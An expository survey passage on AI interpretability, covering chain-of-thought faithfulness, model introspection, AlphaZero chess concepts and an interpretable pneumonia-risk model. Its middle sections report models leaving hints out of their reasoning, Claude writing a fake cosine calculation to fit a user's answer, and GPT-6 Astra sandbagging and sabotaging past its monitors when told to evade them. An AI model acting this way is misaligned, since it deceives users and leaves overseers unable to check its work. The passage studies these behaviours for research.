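Here n is the number of switched samples, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If 2 samples out of 10 mention the hint, the chance that at least one chosen sample mentions it is 20% when choosing one sample and 1 − 56/252 = 78% when choosing five.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's small model gemma-3-4b mentioned it at a rate of nearly 90% with 16 samples, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. Hints in metadata, or black squares that marked the suggested option, rarely came up, regardless of the number of samples.

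If every question behaved alike, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would still reach 90% over 16 of them, and somebody who read just one explanation would usually not learn about the hint. The result does show that gemma could report the professor's influence, so lack of ability does not explain why it left that influence out of the other samples.

Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether the reasoning text affects the answer. They replaced chains of thought that failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and up to 60% for one model. In a further analysis, they split the hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning, and found that an unmentioned hint can work partly by changing what the model writes.

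The Anthropic researchers traced a case of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude can't compute such a cosine directly. It divided 4 by 5 internally, then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, Claude computed the root and kept its result whatever answer the user suggested.

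A chain of thought can contribute to an answer and still mislead the reader about where its numbers came from. Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the written steps irrelevant. But a user who wants to know whether the model checked her arithmetic or copied it needs to be told that the hint was used.

### What a model is able to report

A model's explanation may leave out something that influenced its answer because the model cannot report it, because training never rewarded reporting it, or because training rewarded leaving it out. Changing the rewards could help in the last two cases, but it may be useless if the information isn't available to whatever part of the network produces explanations.

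Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out what is available. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, adds a step to the logit lens. It first estimates how a small change to an activation vector from an earlier layer would alter the vectors at the last layer, both at the same point in the text and later on. Averaging this over 1,000 texts gives one matrix J per layer:

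J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h,

p = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Here h is the earlier vector, and the second line is the logit lens formula with J added. The averaging is meant to pick out words the model could write if the occasion arose, not only the word it is about to write. The researchers use "J-space component" for the part of an activation vector that a small number of these words, usually 25 at most, can describe. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

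In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its internal representation of the chosen item with that of another. Replacing only the J-space component brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing everything else, which made up about 93% of the representation. Most of the model's representation of an item therefore has little influence on whether the model names it.

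Another experiment tested introspection, meaning a model's ability to report its own internal state. The researchers told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought, and added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the prompt. In most trials it reported the right word. This is good evidence that some reports depend on internal states, but it doesn't make such reports trustworthy. When the researchers implanted nothing but began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had shown "elephant" while the model read the prompt, so even this false answer reflected something inside the model.

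A model's report can also fail to reflect the process it is supposed to describe. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the J-space vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so the process that wrote the Spanish did not depend on the representation that the report relied on.

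Sometimes information isn't in a form the model can report until somebody asks for it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers put a question about line length before the same text, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 points in the text, and the model answered 46. The result was similar across 11 passages. A user who asks only after the model has finished may therefore get a worse account than one who says at the start what she wants to know.

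These results make it plausible that Claude told its story about carrying the 1 because it couldn't report what it had actually done. Claude can make some steps of arithmetic reportable. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5. But those are results that each have a name, whereas "roughly 92, and ending in 5" describes a procedure within a single addition. That is closer to line-breaking, which the model does without any number showing in the lens. However, the lens reads only concepts that fit a single token, and it worked poorly for number words, so an empty reading doesn't prove that the model couldn't put something into words.

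Inability probably doesn't explain why the models leave out the hints. "A professor suggested C" is a simple sentence, and the same models include it in some samples but not in others.

### What training rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and a model can earn that reward without mentioning what helped it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* examined models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned using them in under 2% of cases. In general, training on final answers made models only modestly more likely to disclose what helped them, and the gains levelled off.

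Whether a model mentions a hint can also depend on whether the hint helps. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps a harmful hint gets mentioned because it conflicts with the model's own working and the conflict has to be resolved, while a helpful one just shortens the working. If so, the model leaves out helpful hints because it can solve the puzzle without mentioning them, not because it is hiding them.

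Training can also teach a model to keep quiet, as it did when researchers penalised some of the models with planted secrets for confessing. It is harder to tell whether this has happened to an ordinary model, because outsiders rarely know what its developer rewarded. A developer could do it unintentionally if the people who rate answers prefer ones that sound independent, since a model that never mentions the professor would then score better. This could explain why GPT-OSS-120B's final answers never mentioned the hint, but the model may instead have learned only to be brief.

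### Tasks that need the reasoning

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questions whether these omissions matter much for safety. It concludes that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model has little need to write down a hint that gives the answer outright, but if the hint is a formula that takes ten steps to solve, the model may have to write out the steps, and anyone reading them can see what it is doing.

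METR tested this with modified versions of Anthropic's hint experiments. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, the models were almost always faithful when the task was too complex to do without a chain of thought. METR also built a detector that could usually tell from the reasoning that a model had used a hint, even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

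If this holds up, reading a model's scratchpad should help reveal elaborate misbehaviour such as a long cyberattack, which should need a lot of planning. It would help a loan applicant less, because a postcode may sway a model without any written reasoning, leaving nothing on the scratchpad to find. The argument also depends on how much a model can do without writing, which developers can change.

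### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

Monitorability is how well a person or a program can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, reported that monitorability had decreased compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and they sometimes missed its acts of sabotage too. The more detailed system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra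 model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and says it holds for most output lengths.

Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast. Months earlier, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. It counted this in favour of monitoring, because a model that can't choose what to write can't easily leave things out. That argument no longer applies to Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

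OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which somebody instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as one would expect from METR's argument. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra revealed less there.

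Forkast also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that lets a network process its activations repeatedly before it produces any text. If that is right, Astra can do more without the scratchpad, and fewer tasks will force it to write its reasoning down. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Attempts to train disclosure

Zaman and Srivastava warn that the obvious remedy, rewarding models for mentioning what influenced them, could backfire if developers reward the mention itself. A model could get a perfect score on a hint test by saying in every answer that it had noticed a hint, whether or not the hint made any difference. A fair test would also have to count false admissions, using cases where the hint was present and the answer stayed the same.

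Young describes another approach, Faithful CoT by Lyu and colleagues, which guarantees that the answer follows from the written steps. The model translates a question into a program, and a computer runs it. This suits arithmetic and logic but not open-ended questions. Even where it works, a hint could influence how the model writes the program, and the program would not show that influence.

Gurnee and colleagues used a method called counterfactual reflection training, which interrupts a model in the middle of a task, asks it to reflect, and trains it to state certain ethical principles in reply. The model then behaved better in the same situations without any interruption, although nobody had trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

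This suggests that training a model's reports can change the process behind them, which could help or complicate disclosure. A model that learned to say "I relied on the professor" might start to represent that influence in a form it can report, or it might begin to rely on the professor less. In the experiment, though, researchers taught the model principles they had chosen in advance and measured whether its behaviour improved. To train a model to report why it gave a particular answer, someone would first have to know the true reason. In a hint experiment, the researchers know it because they supplied the hint. To learn how a model added 36 and 59, researchers had to trace the calculation.

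## Chess concepts that AlphaZero used and human players lacked

Once researchers had traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they could explain it in a couple of sentences, because people already have the ideas of a rough estimate and a last digit. A program that is better at its task than any person may rely on ideas that people don't have. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind the move.

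Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero used and human players lacked, so that they could teach them to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* represents machine knowledge (M) and human knowledge (H) as two overlapping circles, with these concepts in M − H, the part outside human knowledge. The researchers first described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which proposes using the "hidden knowledge" in highly capable systems to help human experts improve.

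AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet much of what it learned is also known to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network. Players had also picked up ideas by studying AlphaZero's games, but people tend to notice what fits the ideas they already have. Schut and colleagues therefore started from the network's activations instead.

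### From a preferred plan to a vector

In any position, AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore continuations, and AlphaZero follows the line that the search rates highest. Researchers can compare that line with lower-rated ones.

Schut and colleagues assume that there is usually a concept behind the choice. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it makes the pieces more active, the activations along that line should contain more of whatever represents activity. They also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, as a probe does. For each concept, they look for the vector v that makes

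|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_n|

as small as possible while satisfying

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) is the activation vector t moves into the chosen line and z⁻(t) is the one t moves into a worse line. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of v to zero. This fits their definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge, which should contain nothing irrelevant. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a usable version must require the left side to be larger by some margin.)

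If an activation vector had only three numbers, the chosen line might have (2, 5, 1) at one step and the worse line (2, 3, 4). The vector (0, 1, 0) would meet the condition, because 5 is more than 3, but so would (0, 0, −1), because −1 is more than −4. If the two lines had (4, 6, 5) and (3, 3, 3) at the next step, only (0, 1, 0) would still meet it. More comparisons narrow the choice further, so the researchers added worse lines that branch off from the chosen one at later moves. They left out lines that AlphaZero rated about as highly as the chosen one, since there may be no particular reason for choosing between those. When a plan is meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

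### Filtering the candidates

This method produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. To improve their chances of finding advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 points stronger than the other on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength.

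They then tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The examples for a given v, called prototypes, were positions in which the chosen line and a worse one satisfy the condition above. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because learning from a stronger player might improve its chess whatever the positions.

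The student learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played similar positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The remaining concepts had to be new to people. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. Writing h₁ to h_k for the directions from human games and a₁ to a_k for those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score of a concept is

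min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + β_k h_k)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γ_k a_k)‖²,

where the β's and γ's are the weights that rebuild v as closely as possible. Each term measures how much of v is left over. A positive score therefore means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. The two filters together leave fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates.

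A comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games gave a separate reason to expect some new concepts. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. But human players may know concepts that don't appear in their games. For example, two strong players may both understand a plan but never use it because each prevents the other from carrying it out.

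### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. To cover more concepts, Schut and colleagues gave each player a different set of three or four, making 13 in total. Each player worked through three phases:

1. They solved about four puzzles per concept without help. The puzzles were prototypes of the concepts.
2. They studied the same puzzles together with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated.
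3. They solved new puzzles that used the same concepts.

Nobody described the concepts to the players or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

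The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for these counts. The gain is probably still more than chance would produce, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

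A more serious problem is the lack of a control group. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided them at random and had only a few per concept. The players may also have learned only that AlphaZero's answer tends to be the odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues think such priming is less likely in players this strong, who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, but they don't rule it out. They had used a control when they taught the networks. The equivalent here would be to show other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then give them the same test.

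That control matters because people can learn from a superhuman program without anyone extracting its concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved by adopting unconventional strategies from AI. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats the chess study as a demonstration that interpretability can transfer knowledge from machines to people. The scores suggest that the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero's solutions, but they don't show how much extracting the concepts contributed. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

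### A bishop that takes a detour

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing one square to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the grandmaster's square. The detour seems only to have let Black move a pawn.

A few moves later, White lets Black capture the queen and gets only a knight and a bishop in return. Players usually value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six together, so most would reject the exchange. White also gets no quick checkmate and simply continues bringing out pieces. But White's position is better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

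Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn in front of its own king, which goes against the usual advice to keep the king safe. The grandmaster missed both ideas and called the pawn plan "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

### Knowledge without a word for it

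When a Taboo model conceals the word "smile", extracting the word reveals the whole secret. Schut and colleagues had the vector for their concept, examples of it and a grandmaster who had apparently begun to use it, but they still couldn't say exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Their best description, that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, would fit much of good chess.

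Schut and colleagues also graphed how the vector relates to concepts that people have already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. These links help to place the concept but don't define it. They point out that any description in ordinary language will make a concept sound like existing ones, so a new concept may need a new term. Until it has one, knowledge of the concept is tacit, much like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and they taught it the same way, through examples and practice.

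### Coining words for machines and people

Hewitt and colleagues propose creating such terms on purpose. Their method adds a new word, with its own vector, to a language model's vocabulary. They put the word into prompts and use preference training to adjust its vector until the model favours the better response in each pair. They leave the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaves as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the word.

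They tried this on Gemma with three words. One replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Gemma never met the length requirements in the test with the ordinary word, but met them much more often with the new one. Another word was used to request variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten uniformly random guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

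Those two words convey human concepts to a machine. Only the third conveys a machine's concept to humans, as words for AlphaZero's concepts would have to. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused. On average, Gemma scored its "good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and its "not good" ones 3.2. This comparison doesn't show whether the new word captures Gemma's standards any better than the English word "good" would.

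Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words might express any concept, but say it would be too cumbersome. People who have the word "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be hard if they had to describe a house each time. They also argue that a new label discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as a familiar human one. They acknowledge, though, that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

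Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked models to define new words they had been trained on. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one model's definition included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt and measured whether it had the intended effect on the model's behaviour. Some definitions contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but affect the model in a similar way, so a definition can pass this test even if it doesn't help a person understand the new word.

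### The model as a teacher

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try moves and see AlphaZero's replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes treating interpretability as a conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer help without waiting for the right question.

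They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles slightly harder than the player could solve alone. All their examples are hypothetical, and they expect such teaching to be hard to evaluate because each learner will take the conversation in a different direction.

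Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation may miss important behaviours, especially if the model is trying to deceive the user. They say that methods which inspect the model's internals may be more suitable for high-stakes uses, such as checking for hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two by altering part of a network while questioning the model about the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see.

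Even an honest model is limited as a teacher because, as Kim and colleagues note, models often don't know why they behave as they do. Claude, for example, explains its addition by describing how to carry the 1, so a student taught this way would learn the school method rather than the one Claude used.

### Did the players learn AlphaZero's concept?

The grandmasters, too, may have learned a simplification of what AlphaZero uses. The vector v is already simplified, because the method looks for a single direction with few non-zero entries and tries to explain each plan with one concept when there may be several. The players never saw the vector and formed their own ideas from the moves. A rule of thumb such as "look for a quiet move before attacking" might have raised their scores even if AlphaZero uses nothing like it. The filter for teachability also favours concepts that a few examples can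 convey, so it may have removed harder ones before any person saw them.

Kim and colleagues propose a test that could help show whether a person and a machine share a concept. After learning the concept, the person predicts whether it applies to new examples, and researchers compare the predictions with the machine's own values. For AlphaZero, they could calculate those values from v. Schut and colleagues instead scored the players' moves, which shows whether the lesson was useful but not whether the player and AlphaZero share the concept. Researchers could also change AlphaZero's activations along v and check whether its moves change as the player expects. No published study seems to have done either test with grandmasters.

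*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a chess-playing network's concepts became less human-like as the network grew stronger. Probes trained to detect human concepts in ordinary chess also lost accuracy on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A human label may therefore describe a network's activations well in familiar positions and badly elsewhere, as a simplification would. But the accuracy may have dropped because the probes learned patterns specific to ordinary chess.

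*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores an explanation of a move by how well the motif it describes carries over to new positions. Leading language models scored poorly when asked directly for explanations, and often relied on surface features of the board. The paper's method, BinProp, has the models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not in the other. Schut and colleagues compare lines in a similar way, but BinProp gives its result in words. BinProp nearly tripled the average score. The test can expose an explanation that fits only one position, but it doesn't check whether the engine chose its move for the reason given.

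A simplified version of the concept may be enough for a player, because it can help them win games even if AlphaZero uses something more complicated. The difference would matter to someone who wants to predict what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation, where the simplified concept and the real one could lead to different actions.

Learning new concepts from models is harder in science than in chess. A chess player who suspects that a concept is wrong can test it against an engine in minutes, whereas a biologist may have to run an experiment. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports mixed results from attempts to make discoveries by interpreting scientific models. Work on protein models has shown promise, results from single-cell models have been more discouraging, and the gap between prediction and explanation is starkest in models that learn physics. The paper's main criticism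 is that interpretability studies the model and not the world, so even a perfectly faithful account of a model could describe the model's mistake. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) covers models trained on structured data, such as tables, time series and measurements of genes. People can already use these models' predictions, but the paper identifies no validated way to turn what the models have learned into reliable explicit knowledge.

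## What doctors knew about asthma and a pneumonia model did not

The grandmasters lacked a concept that AlphaZero used. In a medical project of the 1990s, by contrast, doctors knew something about their own practice that a model needed but that its training data did not contain.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The project's researchers compared several kinds of model, including one that learned rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". On one of the project's datasets, this model also learned that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

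Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model's rule that asthma patients were at lower risk of dying did match the records. Doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

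The doctors knew about the practice. The records reflected its effect on deaths, but none of the 46 features describing each patient covered treatment, so no model could have learned that treatment was the reason. The modellers apparently knew about neither the practice nor its effect until the rule learner produced a rule they could read. Caruana and colleagues are sure that the project's neural networks, its most accurate models, had learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in them.

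The modellers knew that something like this could happen. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) points out that every patient in the data had been in hospital, so the model had learned to predict "low risk for inpatient mortality". *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) states the resulting assumption that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Asthma patients violate that assumption. For the modellers this was a known unknown, since they knew the assumption might fail but not for which patients.

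Testing could not have exposed the problem. Ambrosino and colleagues report that the project's doctors wanted the death rate among patients labelled low-risk to be at most about 1%. One set of rules met this standard. It labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those died. But the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so labelling an asthma patient low-risk would have counted as correct if the patient survived because of intensive care. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, which Cooper and colleagues rule out as unethical.

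### Why nobody had mentioned it

None of these papers explains why the doctors had not volunteered the fact. The most likely reason is that nobody had asked and it was obvious to them.

Doctors worked on the project from early on. According to Cooper and colleagues, clinical experts reviewed more than 250 recorded findings and picked the 46 that they knew or suspected were linked to death from pneumonia. They also divided measurements such as sodium level into medically meaningful ranges. Asthma was one of the 46 findings, so the experts had told the modellers that it mattered. But a doctor asked for findings linked to death has no particular reason to describe who goes to intensive care. The doctors might have mentioned it if asked which of these patients they treated differently.

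Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge*, distinguish strong tacit knowledge, which nobody can put into words, from weak tacit knowledge, which people could state but usually don't. The doctors' knowledge that asthma patients received intensive care was the weak kind, since any of them could have described the practice in a sentence. The asthma rule prompted them to do so, as a good question would have, because anyone with medical training would want to dispute it.

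### A model made of separate terms

The project's leaders decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had got wrong. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example: if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. The leaders instead chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature a weight. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that error by changing one weight.

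Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible model that people can still read. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own term and adds the terms up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n).

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when death and survival are equally likely and negative when survival is more likely. The constant b sets the average risk. Each x is one fact about the patient, such as age, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see how much each age adds to or subtracts from the risk. The full pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs of features. The pair terms appear as coloured maps.

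Suppose an 86-year-old woman with asthma has pneumonia. About 10% of patients die, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.20. In the published model, being 86 adds 0.35. The paper shows the asthma term only in a graph, so assume that it is −0.40 and that everything else about her adds up to zero. The model converts the total s to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
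|---|---|---|
| −0.40, as learned | −2.20 + 0.35 − 0.40 = −2.25 | 9.5% |
| 0, after deleting the term | −2.20 + 0.35 = −1.85 | 13.6% |
| +0.40, after an expert redraws it | −2.20 + 0.35 + 0.40 = −1.45 | 19.0% |

The model as learned puts her risk slightly below average. Deleting the term puts it above average, and redrawing the term doubles the original estimate. Neither edit changes the prediction for anyone with an average value on that term. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not systematically raise or lower predictions.

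The dataset contained 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which in this case is how reliably a model ranks patients who died above those who survived. They also tried the method on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

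| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single features only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (each correcting the ones before) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model therefore gave up almost no accuracy. The comparison does not include the neural networks of the 1990s, but Caruana and colleagues say those networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. On the project's other dataset, the networks had led by much more, 0.86 to 0.77, so choosing logistic regression there meant a real loss of accuracy.

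### What the graphs brought up

The additive model learned that asthma lowers risk, as the earlier models had. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar cause, since patients with these conditions may get care sooner or more of it. They recommend investigating before anyone edits those terms.

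Another graph surprised them. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients and never between 40 and 120, so they inferred that the database entered normal rates as zero. Cooper and colleagues, working on the same project, had already explained this in a note under a table in 1997. Caruana was a co-author of both papers.

A graph can show that a term is wrong but not what its value should be. The +0.40 in the example is a guess, and any expert would also have to guess, because the data contain hardly any information about how asthma patients fare without intensive care. Removing asthma from the data and retraining is risky too. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining graphs would change wherever features are correlated, so wheezing, for example, might take on part of the asthma effect, which would then be harder to recognise.

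Changing what the model predicts may be a better remedy. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used records of 2,287 patients, including people treated at home, to predict "dire outcomes": death, severe complications and admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. They chose this target because doctors weigh more than the risk of death when they decide where to treat someone. It would also help with asthma, because a patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure would count as having had a dire outcome. It wouldn't help with patients whom doctors sent to intensive care only as a precaution.

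### Asking people what a model should know

In the pneumonia project, people happened to raise the right objection when they read the model. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) instead asked people in advance what a model ought to rely on, then compared their answers with what it did rely on. They worked with classifiers that name the type of room in a photograph, and looked for errors made with high confidence.

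In one example, a classifier labels a kitchen as a conference room. It relied on a chair and the ceiling, but people say it should have used the microwave, oven, counter and sink. The chair and ceiling explain only part of the mistake. The list of missed objects helps find other kitchens that the classifier will get wrong.

The method first groups similar photographs and picks a representative from each group. Two sets of people then work on the representatives:

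- For the "should know" task, a program lists the objects in the photograph and the relations between them. People correct the list, rate how relevant each item is to recognising the room, add anything missing, and choose the smallest set of items that would be enough.
- For the "really knows" task, people see a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the classifier. They draw boxes around the highlighted objects, name them and rate their relevance.

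An object counts as missing if people consider it essential but the classifier did not use it, and as spurious if it is irrelevant but the classifier used it. A missing object might give "kitchen, missing oven, labelled conference room". The method then assumes that other photographs in the same group share the fault, and flags those the classifier labels with high confidence.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted errors so that they would know which ones to look for. For example, they changed the training photographs so that beds appeared only in bedrooms, which taught the classifier to call any room with a bed a bedroom. They trained other classifiers on kitchens without ovens. With 300 annotated photographs per collection, the method found about 60% of the planted errors in the first collection and 42% in the second. The false alarm rate varied a great deal. In the first collection,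 91% of the photographs the method flagged for a spurious object were errors of that type, compared with 52% of those it flagged for a missing object.

The method beat the query-by-query search of Lakkaraju and colleagues by 31% on a combined score for false alarms and missed errors. In one setting in the paper's own results, however, the older method found 63% of the errors and the new one found 53%, although the paper says the new method did best on every measure.

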